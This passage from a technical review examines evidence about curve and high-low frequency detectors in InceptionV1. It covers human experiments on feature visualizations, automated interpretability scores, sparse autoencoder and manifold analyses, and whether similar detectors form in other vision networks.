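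VITAL provides less independent evidence than an ordinary visualization because its pictures partly summarize the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. They therefore can't correct a misleading set of photographs as easily. If the top photographs for a curve detector show clocks, the method depends on its relevance estimates to remove the clocks. Sorting the activation values also discards where each activation occurred. Görgün and colleagues report that this loses local detail and can produce unrealistic structure, for instance in a picture of a Persian cat. It could be a bigger problem for curves, because the same short line segments can form an arc or a jumble depending on their positions.

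Geirhos and colleagues asked anyone who proposes a new method to run their test. Görgün and colleagues report other measures and do not cite the test. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies a version of it, with Pearson correlations averaged over all layers, to a method that exaggerates a feature in a natural image. The resulting images resemble photographs of the category more than those photographs resemble each other, which the article calls a "super-natural score".

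An image can match photographs' activations better than another photograph does by being more typical of the category, without being more natural. Suppose that each photograph's activations combine a pattern common to the category with an unrelated pattern of its own, and that two photographs correlate at 0.25. An image with only the common pattern would correlate with each of them at $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$. An image that starts as a photograph also has an advantage in this test, because an unchanged photograph of the right category passes automatically. With strong constraints that keep the image close to natural ones, the method scores very well in early layers but worse in later ones.

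Some researchers still use the older 2017 method. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies it with default settings to visualize directions that represent concepts such as "boat" and "horse". The resulting images agree with the example photographs for each concept, but the evidence for this is a visual comparison.

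## How well people predict neurons from feature visualizations

The theorems leave room for people to read the visualizations of trained neurons correctly most of the time, and one can measure how often they do. If a visualization explains a neuron, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which of two new images activates the neuron more. Random guessing gives 50%. People may beat 50% for reasons that have nothing to do with the visualization, so a good experiment also tests people who see no explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines "explanation utility" as the difference:

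$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people could predict which images activate neurons in InceptionV1. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment. One side of the screen showed nine visualizations optimized to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, and the other side showed nine optimized to activate it as weakly as possible. Between them were two ImageNet photographs from opposite ends of the neuron's activation range, and participants had to pick the one that activates it strongly. In other rounds, the examples were photographs instead of visualizations, or there were no examples.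 The 45 neurons came from the nine layers from mixed3a to mixed5b.

People were right 82% of the time with visualizations and close to chance without examples. The explanation utility was therefore about 30 percentage points, so visualizations clearly carry information about neurons. But with photographs as examples, people were right 92% of the time, felt more confident, and gave their correct answers 3.7 seconds sooner on average. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped more.

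In a second experiment with 23 people and 80 neurons, 20 of them from the first experiment, participants were correct 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with visualizations. With a single strongly activating example instead of eighteen examples, accuracy fell to 73% and 64%. The 13 lay participants did about as well as the experts.

Photographs have an advantage here because the images people choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to describe how a neuron behaves on natural images. That is a fair answer if the goal is to predict activations, but it doesn't settle whether people have learned what causes them. A person who sees nine clocks will correctly choose a tenth without knowing that the neuron responds to the curve of the rim, so the task doesn't measure whether a visualization helps people tell these two explanations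 apart.

People did only slightly better on hand-picked neurons, which *Feature Visualization* had displayed in 2017, than on random ones. This is reassuring for the Circuits researchers, because critics had suspected that such published examples are unusually easy to interpret.

Correct predictions may not reflect understanding. Participants rated how intuitively the visualizations of three neurons explained photographs that activate those neurons, and the ratings varied widely around a neutral average. Borowski and colleagues also admit that participants often surprised them by picking the right photograph, and that they could not say how the participants had done it.

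### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested people's understanding of causes more directly. They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, it was where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy that still activates the neuron more. Both copies show the same object, such as a clock, so recognizing it is no longer enough, and participants have to know which part of the picture matters to the activation.

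The results come from 250 crowd workers, 50 in each of five conditions, and 18 neurons. People who saw no examples were right 60% of the time. Those who saw visualizations reached 67% (the abstract gives 68%), and those who saw photographs did about equally well, whether the photographs were intact or blurred everywhere except in the patch that matters most. The two lead researchers also did the task in every condition and beat the crowd workers by only 1 to 6 percentage points, so inattention can't be the main reason for the workers' low scores.

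Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the earlier task online with 260 people, and photographs won again. These are the main results for InceptionV1, with chance at 50% throughout:

| Task | Participants | Neurons | No examples | Visualizations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first lab experiment | 10 | 45 | Close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Two photographs, second lab experiment (eighteen examples) | 23 | 80 | Not tested | 72% | 91% |
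| Two photographs, online | 260 | 9 | Not tested | 65% | 84% |
| Covered patch, online | 250 | 18 | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

The fifth group in the covered-patch experiment saw five photographs and four visualizations together, which is close to how the Circuits researchers work. This group did no better than the groups that saw only one kind of image. It should have done best if, as Olah and colleagues had argued, each kind makes up for a weakness of the other.

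The tie between visualizations and photographs is a problem for the claim that visualizations give special causal insight. If visualizations show what causes a neuron to activate and photographs show only what accompanies the cause, people should have predicted better with visualizations. But the task left little room for any explanation to help. Accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher in the best condition than with no examples, and always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered scores about 63%. A real but modest advantage for visualizations could have gone unnoticed.

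The covered square also tests whether people can locate the cause, not whether they can identify it. A square over the rim of a clock hides both the curve and the metal, so someone who thinks the neuron detects shiny metal would choose the same copy as someone who thinks it detects curves. Drawn curves can distinguish these two beliefs.

### Less extreme photographs

Both tasks use photographs from the very top of a neuron's activation range. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the choice between two photographs with less extreme photographs, using two versions of ResNet-50, a later image network. The examples were the same extreme images as before, but the photographs to choose between came from the 99th, then the 95th and 85th percentiles of the neuron's activations.

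Accuracy fell sharply at the first step, and with visualizations it fell almost to chance. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the neuron more than 99% of photographs do, so this doesn't test faint responses. The neurons that were easiest to predict at the extremes did not reliably stay easy to predict. The harder task would be unfair if a neuron's moderate responses had a different cause from its strongest ones. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this in the activations of 15 InceptionV1 neurons and found a single smooth peak for each, with no separate cluster at the top. But two causes whose activations overlap could also produce a smooth peak.

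People who saw visualizations of a neuron's extremes could barely predict its other values. Of the human experiments, this one is probably the strongest evidence against naming neurons from visualizations. The result might be different in InceptionV1, where nobody ran this harder version of the experiment.

### Are newer networks easier to interpret?

The 2023 study was designed mainly to compare networks. There was reason to hope that larger ones would have clearer neurons, because having more neurons might reduce the need for superposition, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

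The nine networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images collected from the web. Zimmermann and colleagues picked 84 neurons at random from each network and had 30 people judge each neuron. More than 1,900 people took part, though only 76,000 of over 130,000 responses passed the quality checks.

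With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, were somewhat harder. For all seven networks where people saw both kinds of example, photographs helped more than visualizations.

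Visualizations of one ResNet-50, trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, helped people more than those of any other network except InceptionV1. This fits the theorems, under which a function's extremes can be informative when the function can't change too steeply, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

InceptionV1 was a good choice for the Circuits researchers, and possibly a lucky one, because feature visualization works comparatively well on it, perhaps because people developed the method on this network. Zimmermann and colleagues had to choose new settings for every neuron in the other networks, since the usual ones did not carry over.

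### Scoring neurons without people

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 neurons in this way would cost about $25,000, by the estimate of Zimmermann and colleagues. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. For each photograph $q$ that a participant would have to judge, the program computes

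$$D(q) = \text{average similarity to the strong examples} - \text{average similarity to the weak examples}$$

and then the probability of a correct choice:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(D(q^+) - D(q^-))\big)$$

Here $q^+$ is the photograph that activates the neuron strongly, $q^-$ is the one that activates it weakly, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The constant $\alpha$ sets how far a given difference moves the probability from 50%. Suppose the strong photograph has an average similarity of 0.5 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the weak photograph has 0.3 and 0.4. The difference is (0.5 − 0.3) − (0.3 − 0.4) = 0.3, so the program gives the right answer a probability above 50%. A neuron's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such pairs.

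The program's scores for individual neurons correlate at 0.80 with people's scores, which is about as high as possible because the human scores are noisy. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest neurons in InceptionV1 and in a ResNet-50 from those nobody had tested yet. The 236 people they then recruited did best on the neurons the program had rated easiest and worst on those it had rated hardest.

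The researchers then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. Networks that classify images more accurately tend to have neurons that are harder to interpret, and neurons also tend to become harder to interpret as a network trains. This result revises that of the 2023 study, which found no relation between accuracy and interpretability for photographs among its nine networks.

A high score means that the images at each end of a neuron's range look alike and differ from those at the other end, but it doesn't mean that anyone has identified what causes the neuron to activate. Since these scores use photographs, a curve detector whose top photographs all show clocks could score very well as a "clock detector". *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers related automatic measures, including one for polysemanticity, which would help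 find neurons whose top examples fall into several unrelated groups. It wouldn't help if every example contained both a clock and a curve, because the examples wouldn't form separate groups.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested features extracted from six vision transformers with sparse autoencoders, rather than single neurons. It analyzed 377 participants' answers about where a feature would fire in a new image and what it represents. Four general-purpose networks, including CLIP and DINOv3, had less interpretable features than the two trained on labelled images. Unlike the 2024 study of neurons, the paper found no correlation between interpretability and performance on any benchmark it examined. Features that fire in a small part of the image tended to be easier to interpret. The study extends the finding that newer networks are not automatically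 easier to interpret, but it didn't test whether people can learn anything from a feature visualization.

### The early layers of InceptionV1

Only a small part of this evidence concerns the layers where the Circuits researchers found their curve and high-low frequency detectors. The first lab experiment included five neurons from mixed3a and five from mixed3b, but not 3b:379. The covered-patch experiment included two from each layer, none from the 5-by-5 branch that contains the curve detectors.

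Borowski and colleagues had expected visualizations to work better in early layers, which are close to the pixels, but they did not. Neurons in mixed3a seemed slightly harder to predict than most, both from visualizations and from photographs. For example, neuron 3a:189 appears to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. The distinction was surprisingly clear in the photographs but surprisingly unclear in the visualizations, where the lines seemed to run in random directions. Seven out of ten people predicted correctly with visualizations, and eight out of ten with photographs. Borowski and colleagues suspect that their settings were partly to blame, including the penalty that makes visualizations of the same neuron differ from one another.

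In the covered-patch experiment, people did clearly worse than chance on just one neuron, 3b:430. It is hard to learn much from this because the square covers only 16% of the picture, and an early neuron may respond to a texture that fills all of it. Moving the square would then make little difference.

These experiments also measure something different from what the Circuits researchers studied. The lab experiments defined a neuron's activation as its average over all positions in the image, before the ReLU, and used that average to choose the photographs and optimize the visualizations. A neuron like 3b:379 typically has a value of around −200 before the ReLU. If one clear curve raises it to 800 at one of the 784 (28 × 28) positions in mixed3b and the rest stay at −200, the average is about −199. A picture that gives −150 everywhere has a much higher average, although the neuron never fires.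 For such a neuron, the "strongly activating" photographs may be those with faint traces of curve all over, and a participant who looks for one clear curve could choose wrongly.

The participants also had much less information and fewer tools than the Circuits researchers. Crowd workers in the covered-patch experiment took about 4 to 9 seconds per answer and saw one neuron at a time. They could not compare a curve detector with detectors for other orientations, inspect its weights or draw a test image. A fairer experiment on the curve detectors would show people patches the size of the receptive field, drawn from every level of activation at a single position, and ask them to predict which patch makes the neuron fire more.

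## Whether single neurons are the right unit for curves

The prediction experiments are based on the assumption that each neuron has its own meaning. The original work on curves already contained a reason to doubt this. The Circuits researchers claimed that the ten curve neurons in mixed3b together cover all orientations, but their circular plot of the neurons' tuning curves has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom.

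The researchers pointed out the gaps themselves, and explained them partly by noting that the network also has "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations and help fill the gaps. These neurons are not among the ten curve detectors. They are also awkward units of explanation, because their activation doesn't show which of the two curves is in the image. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge, in their article on symmetry, that some families have "holes" where a rotated neuron is missing.

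The effect of a gap depends on the width of the tuning curves. Suppose each is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. If the ten neurons are evenly spaced, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, and a curve oriented halfway between two of them excites each at 67% of its maximum. If one neuron is missing, the gap is 72 degrees, and a curve oriented in the middle excites each neighbour at only 20%. A later neuron that adds up curves of all orientations, such as a circle detector, would get less than a third as much input from that part of the circle unless other neurons made up for it.

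### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

Superposition could explain the double curve neurons, with two orientations sharing one neuron. Later layers can still distinguish the two orientations, because each also activates different curve neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering features that a layer stores in this way. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

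$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ lists the activations at one position in the image, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is (never below zero), and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the directions, the constant and the rule for computing $f_i$ to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\Big\| x - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

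The first part is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty (also called the L1 penalty), which adds $\lambda$ to the loss for every unit of feature activity. Without it, an autoencoder with more features than neurons could reconstruct the activations in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless.

An invented example shows why the penalty helps. Neuron A responds to left curves, neuron B to right curves, and neuron D to both. A left curve gives A = 0.8 and D = 0.6, and a right curve gives B = 0.8 and D = 0.6. If each feature matches one neuron, the autoencoder needs two features to describe a left curve, with a total activity of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. A single "left curve" feature that points 0.8 along A and 0.6 along D describes the same curve with an activity of 1. Both descriptions are exact, but the second has the lower penalty, so training favours it and neuron D no longer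 has a feature of its own.

### New curve features and a split neuron

Gorton applied this method to the first five layers of InceptionV1 and presented the results at a 2024 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. In mixed3b, she trained the SAE only on the 5-by-5 branch, where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors. She allowed the SAE 768 features, eight times the number of neurons in the branch (96). She trained it on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph until it had processed 5 billion sets of activations.

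Most positions in a photograph, such as those in the background, produce little activity. To save computing time, Gorton sampled positions with stronger activations more often. This is sensible for finding features, but it means the SAE learned less about faint responses, and the main doubts about 3b:379 concern its faint responses.

She then tested the features on the same kind of drawn curves that the Circuits researchers had used. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded most to orientations in the gaps, and together they filled several of those gaps.

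The new features are directions across existing neurons, so the activity of mixed3b already contained these orientations. Finding a direction that responds to a certain orientation is not hard. With the bell curves assumed above, adding two neighbouring neurons 36 degrees apart gives a single peak halfway between them, and nobody would call that discovering a new detector. Gorton's features are more interesting because the SAE was trained without any information about curves. It found them because they were an efficient way to describe activations from photographs.

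The most striking example is neuron 3b:359, a double curve neuron. Of the three features with the largest weights on it, one responds to left curves, one to right curves, and one to both. Gorton suspected that the double feature was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with higher penalties. As the penalty rose, the double feature's maximum activation fell and the maximum activations of the two single-curve features increased.

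This is expected if 3b:359 holds two features in superposition. But a higher penalty favours descriptions with less total activity, as in the example with neurons A, B and D, so it would push towards this result whether or not later layers treat the two curves separately. All three runs used the same network and differed only in the penalty the experimenter chose. The weights into mixed4a would be better evidence. If later neurons excited by left curves combine 3b:359 with other left-curve neurons and have negative weights on right-curve neurons, the network does separate the two.

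The method also split neurons outside the curve family. Neuron 3b:376 responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and the SAE divided it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. In the second layer, the method split a neuron that Olah and colleagues had been unable to classify. The resulting features respond to brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges.

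Gorton called her paper "a very early report" and presented its results as examples. She believed they were typical but did not try to show this systematically. She doesn't report how many of the 768 features a person can interpret, or how much of the branch's activity the SAE fails to reconstruct. Readers would need both numbers to judge whether features are better units than neurons for the whole branch. The evidence is stronger for the curve family because the drawn curves test each feature directly.

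### A copy of the network that behaved differently

The Circuits researchers worked with InceptionV1 in the software framework TensorFlow, but many later researchers use a newer framework, PyTorch. Lucent, a popular PyTorch library for feature visualization, includes a copy of the network. Gorton found that this copy differed slightly from the original in a step called local response normalization, and reported that the differences "significantly modify model behaviour". She fixed them before running her experiments and submitted the correction to the library.

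Local response normalization divides each neuron's output by a measure of how active its neighbours in the list of channels are:

$$\frac{a_i}{\big(k + \alpha \sum_j a_j^2\big)^{\beta}}$$

where $j$ runs over channels close to $i$, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed numbers. InceptionV1 applies this step before mixed3a, so any change in it alters the input of every later layer, even if all the trained weights are correct. A patch with a lot of activity might come out too strong compared with a quiet one, for example.

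An uncorrected copy would probably still contain curve detectors, since the weights that build them are the same. But numbers such as the width of a tuning curve or the share of weak responses could differ from those of the original. Anyone who compares a new result with the 2020 articles therefore needs to know which copy produced it, and papers often don't mention this. Fel and colleagues, for example, don't say which copy they used for their later work on curves.

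### Features in the later layers

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the SAE work to the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. His autoencoders fix the amount of sparsity in advance, without a sparsity penalty, by keeping the 32 most active features at each position and setting the rest to zero. Each autoencoder has 16 times as many features as its layer has neurons. He trained each one on a whole layer instead of one branch because features can spread over several branches. If that also happens in mixed3b, Gorton's SAE would have captured only part of some curve features.

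Bozoukov examined whether branches specialize, meaning that features of one kind concentrate in one branch. For example, in the 5-by-5 branch he found complex geometric shapes in mixed4a, animals in particular poses or positions in mixed4b, and features for particular kinds of dog in the last two layers. A branch of mixed4d with single-position windows contained many colour features. He concluded that, across these layers, similar features tend to be in branches with the same window size.

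His evidence for this concentration is harder to assess. In one of his examples, neurons of the 5-by-5 branch make up about 40% of the norm of a feature in mixed4c. That branch has only 64 of the layer's 512 neurons (12.5%), but if the 40% compares ordinary lengths (L2 norms), a random direction would score about $\sqrt{64/512}$, or 35%. The paper doesn't define the measure precisely enough to tell. It also isn't meant to be a complete catalogue of features, and it uses the Lucent library for its visualizations without mentioning the correction.

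The study is relevant to curves mainly because it shows that SAEs can find describable features in later layers, where the Circuits researchers had more trouble with polysemantic neurons. It doesn't test the curve family or establish whether such features are natural units or just convenient ones.

### One feature for every orientation

An SAE feature with a single direction may also be too small a unit. Fel and colleagues, who include Nick Cammarata from the original project, argue that neurons and SAE features each capture only parts of one structure. A curve's orientation varies continuously and returns to its starting point after a full turn, so as a curve turns in the image, the layer's activations should trace a closed loop, a simple kind of feature manifold. Each curve neuron or SAE feature responds to one stretch of the loop.

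Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article by the interpretability company where many of the same researchers work, distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In "shattering", each small region gets a separate feature. In "compact capture", a few shared features serve as coordinates. "Dilution" is in between, with features that partly overlap. Goodfire observed dilution in real networks, though its examples come from language models.

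A circle of radius 1 shows why an SAE tends towards many features. Four directions (right, left, up and down) can describe every point exactly, but most points then need two active features, with a total activity of up to 1.41. Using only the nearest direction keeps the activity at or below 1 but introduces an error, which averages about 3% of the squared length with ten evenly spaced directions and under 1% with 20. So if the penalty on activity is large enough, the best solution is to cover the circle with narrow features, and a larger SAE will use more of them. Fel and colleagues think this is why Gorton found additional curve detectors.

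Their alternative, the block-sparse featurizer, groups directions into blocks and limits the number of active blocks rather than the number of active directions. In the version they used for curves, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g, \qquad z_g = \gamma\, x D_g^{\top}$$

where $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, all at right angles to each other, $z_g$ lists the coordinates of the activations along those directions, and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor learned in training. $S$ is the set of blocks whose coordinates have the greatest length $\|z_g\|$, and the method sets all other blocks to zero. Unlike the activity of an SAE feature, the coordinates can be negative.

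The length $\|z_g\|$ of a block measures how strongly the feature is present, and the block's coordinates show where on the manifold the activations lie. For a circle with radius $r$, the coordinates are $(r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta)$. The length is $r$ at every angle, so the block stays equally active as the curve turns, while the coordinates record the curve's orientation.

In InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found a single block that was active for drawn curves at every orientation. They had allowed it 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, to see how it would use them. To describe the loop, they split it into harmonics:

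$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \big(p_\omega \cos \omega\theta + q_\omega \sin \omega\theta\big)$$

where $m(\theta)$ is the block's contribution for a curve at orientation $\theta$, and $p_\omega$ and $q_\omega$ are fixed directions. The first harmonic ($\omega = 1$) repeats after a full turn, the second after 180 degrees and the third after 120. They accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation along the loop.

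Fel and colleagues use the second harmonic to explain why some families of curve neurons repeat at 180 degrees instead of 360. A neuron that followed only this harmonic would respond equally to curves facing opposite ways. A mixture of the first and second harmonics could also explain why curve neurons in mixed3a have a second, weaker response to curves facing the opposite way. For instance, $\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta$ is 3 at the preferred orientation, −2 at 90 degrees and 1 at 180 degrees. After the ReLU, these values become 3, 0 and 1.

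But the source Fel and colleagues cite for the 180-degree families supports their explanation less than they suggest. Olah and colleagues wrote that some rotated features repeat at 180 degrees "due to symmetry". Plain lines have that symmetry without any manifold of curves, and Olah and colleagues treat the curve detectors as ten rotated copies around a full circle. The double curve neurons and the neurons with echoes would be better cases for the explanation, but Fel and colleagues don't report testing it on any individual neuron of either kind.

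### Do the harmonics show more than the neurons do?

Harmonics can describe any closed loop, so finding some activity beyond the first harmonic proves little. Fel and colleagues therefore checked whether noise could produce their result. They kept the first harmonic of the input to the block, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total strength, and ran it through the same block. The second and third harmonics then accounted for about 0.04% of the variation each, compared with 18% and 12% for the real curves, so noise does not explain the result.

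Ordinary tuning curves might be. If each of several neurons has the same bell-shaped tuning curve with standard deviation $s$ (in radians), the share of harmonic $\omega$ in their joint activity is proportional to

$$e^{-\omega^2 s^2}$$

wherever their peaks lie. With the standard deviation of 20 degrees assumed earlier, the formula gives shares close to the ones that Fel and colleagues measured in the network's raw response to curves:

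| Harmonic | Bell-shaped tuning curves (calculated) | Raw response of the network | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 44% | 59% |
| 2 | 30% | 26% | 18% |
| 3 | 16% | 17% | 12% |
| 4 | 7% | 7% | 7% |

The width is a free choice, so the good fit at 20 degrees doesn't prove that the tuning curves have this shape. But it does mean that a population of separate curve detectors would produce strong second and third harmonics, so we can't use these harmonics to tell a manifold from a family of neurons.

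The same is true of the block's activity at every orientation. A 16-dimensional block can hold the axes of all ten curve neurons, and it would then be active whenever any of them fired. Neighbouring neurons often fire together, so training would favour putting them in one block in either case. Results for smaller blocks would be more informative, but Fel and colleagues report only the 16-dimensional block for curves.

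The statement that the neurons "read from" the manifold is true only in the geometric sense that each neuron's activation is one coordinate of the point on the loop. The neurons compute their values from mixed3a, not from the block, whose coordinates are calculated from the neurons afterwards.

Fel and colleagues also tested blocks more generally, on artificial data made by adding up known shapes, half of them lines and half curved, four at a time. Their featurizers explained 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an SAE. This shows that the method works if activations are sums of a few manifolds. They also prove that limiting the number of active blocks is the right rule under that assumption, which they describe as a hypothesis about networks.

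Fel and colleagues then compared how many bits each method needs to describe the activations of DINOv3, a much newer vision model. Some of those bits identify the active units. Choosing 8 blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has four directions, choosing the same number of directions separately, 32 out of 16,384, takes about 330. The comparison also counted the bits for the coordinates, the remaining error and the dictionary, so that blocks would not look better if they reconstructed the activations badly. Blocks needed fewer bits in total, and the best size was usually between two and four dimensions. This is decent evidence that many features in DINOv3 have more than one dimension. They did not report the comparison for the curve layer of InceptionV1, where it would bear directly on whether single neurons are the right unit for curves.

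### The case for each unit and a way to decide

The best argument for neurons is that the ReLU acts on each one separately, which makes their axes special, unlike other directions. Ten neurons each have one clean peak, whereas a typical neuron would respond to a mix of orientations if only the loop mattered, because the loop could then lie at almost any angle to these axes. The ten neurons' weights also form patterns that people can read, and the hand-built neurons in *Curve Circuits* reproduce much of their behaviour. Gaps between the peaks are less of a problem if later layers combine the neurons, since an orientation between two peaks still produces a distinctive pair of activations.

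Sparse directions are more useful than single neurons where the neurons are hard to interpret. They explain how the layer can represent orientations for which it has no dedicated neuron, and they split a neuron like 3b:359 into parts that a person can describe. They also preserve most of the Circuits researchers' findings, because several features closely match the original neurons. However, they don't give a fixed number of curve features. If the list depends on the penalty and the size of the SAE, it partly reflects the experimenter's choices.

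Describing the curve detectors as a manifold avoids this problem because the description doesn't depend on the number of detectors. Asking whether InceptionV1 has ten or twenty would then be like asking how many directions there are on a compass. The manifold also explains why the detectors are so alike. But a smooth manifold exists whenever several neurons have smooth, overlapping tuning curves, so this description may be true without adding much to a description of the individual neurons.

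The three accounts make different predictions about what happens as SAEs get larger. One could train SAEs on the same branch with, say, 2, 8, 32 and 128 times as many features as neurons, using several random seeds for each size. One would then record the preferred orientation of each feature that responds to drawn curves, counting features with nearly the same orientation only once because a large SAE might also split curves by colour or texture.

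| Natural unit | Number of preferred orientations as the SAE grows | Agreement between training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Stays close to that of the existing neurons | Features line up with single neurons |
| Sparse directions | Rises, then levels off | Different runs find the same orientations |
| Manifold | Keeps rising | Different runs place the features at different orientations |

Gorton's extra runs changed the penalty but not the number of features, so they don't answer this question. The result might also be mixed, because photographs contain many horizontal and vertical outlines. These could draw features to the same few orientations in every run even if the underlying structure is continuous.

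Such a count would still describe only the activity of mixed3b, not how the rest of the network uses it. To test that, one could replace the curve activity a photograph produces with each method's reconstruction, using the same number of bits for all three, and measure how well the circle detectors in mixed4a keep their original responses. Orientations in the gaps would be the most revealing, because the ten neurons contribute least there. Fel and colleagues did a comparable test of downstream effects in SDXL, an image generator, where moving along a block's manifold changed a generated pretzel.

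## Whether the same detectors form in other networks

The descriptions so far of curve detectors as neurons, directions or a manifold all apply to a single network from 2014. They would be much more useful if similar features and circuits also formed in other networks, a claim known as universality.

Olah and colleagues had a reason to expect the same features to form in different networks. Researchers widely accept that the first layer of a network trained on natural images learns Gabor filters. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would hardly be surprising for those to recur, or for the same weights to connect them. This argument makes universality plausible, but it isn't evidence for it. Olah and colleagues also pointed out that neurons in different networks can have highly correlated activations while detecting different things. For example, a detector of fur texture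 and a detector of dogs' bodies fire at many of the same photographs. Earlier studies had found correlated neurons in different networks, which they considered suggestive but not definitive.

### Three grades of evidence

The standard they proposed instead can be turned into three grades of evidence:

- *Similar neuron:* another network has a neuron that looks like one in InceptionV1, judging by feature visualizations or photographs.
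- *Matching family:* a whole family responds to controlled images as the family in InceptionV1 does, for example with tuning curves that together cover all orientations.
- *Matching circuit:* the same weight structure connects matching features over several layers.

Finding one similar neuron in another network is weak evidence that the same detector formed there, because a layer has hundreds of neurons and the researcher picks the best match. Suppose that one neuron in 200 looks like a curve detector by accident. In a layer of 480 neurons, the chance of finding at least one is 91%. If the researcher instead requires a match for each of eight orientations, the chance of finding all eight by accident is about 1 in 50,000, assuming accidental matches are equally likely to have any of the eight.

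Finding a matching family of curve detectors in another network does not show how that network computes its responses. Two networks could respond alike to drawn curves but use different circuits to do so, and someone who understood one circuit would then have to work out the other from scratch.

### The original comparisons

*Zoom In* presents neurons from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 as curve detectors, alongside those from InceptionV1. The networks differ a lot in design. AlexNet, from 2012, has eight layers, and VGG19 is a plain stack of 19. ResNetV2-50 has 50 layers and adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so features can bypass the block.

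Olah and colleagues also report, without showing pictures, that "a couple low-level features" seem to form in InceptionV3 and in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes rather than objects. They had also seen these features form repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. This repetition is the closest they come to a test across random seeds (the random starting weights for training), but they don't say how many networks they looked at or give a measure of how similar the features were.

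Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, made the broadest claim, that every vision model they had explored in detail contains neurons that detect curves. They traced hints of such neurons back to figures published in 2013. They don't say how many models they had explored, so it's hard to know how much the claim covers.

*Curve Detectors* reports that curve neurons in many networks, including some trained on Places365, show combing, an extra response to short lines at right angles to the curve. This detail is more persuasive than the general claim. A detector doesn't obviously need combing, and nobody would have gone looking for it, so its recurrence is harder to attribute to the researchers' expectations. However, combing is easiest to see in feature visualizations, and the same procedure might favour such lines in any network. Combing also occurs in detectors for lines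 and for other shapes built from lines, so it isn't specific to curves.

All of this amounts to similar neurons in several networks. "Anecdotal", the word that Olah and colleagues chose, is fair.

The evidence that high-low frequency detectors form in other networks is somewhat better. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* pairs neurons from AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 with their closest counterparts in InceptionV1. The matches are single neurons rather than combinations chosen to imitate the originals. Schubert and colleagues write that each network has its own family of these detectors, covering all 360 degrees. But they publish tuning curves only for InceptionV1, so readers have to take the claim about the other networks on trust.

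They also point out that the detectors lie at similar relative depths. The layer's number divided by the total number of layers is about 29% for AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 and about 33% for the two Inception networks. The AlexNet figure is weak evidence of similarity because the network has so few layers that moving up or down by one changes the figure by more than ten percentage points. Its first layer also contains only simple filters, so the second was the earliest place where the detectors could have been. In ResNetV2-50, the same relative depth is more than ten layers in, so the two networks may not build the detectors in the same way.

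Schubert and colleagues examined how AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 build high-low frequency detectors. They factorized the weights feeding into the detectors, approximating those weights by two groups of input neurons. In each network, one group appeared to respond to fine texture and the other to coarse texture. Where one group excited a detector, the other inhibited it, as in InceptionV1.

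This is part of a matching circuit, but it covers only one step, from one layer to the next, and the standard in *Zoom In* requires several layers. AlexNet has only one step to compare, because the inputs are the first-layer filters. The researchers also identified the groups in the other networks from feature visualizations, without repeating the test with artificial textures that makes the InceptionV1 result convincing.

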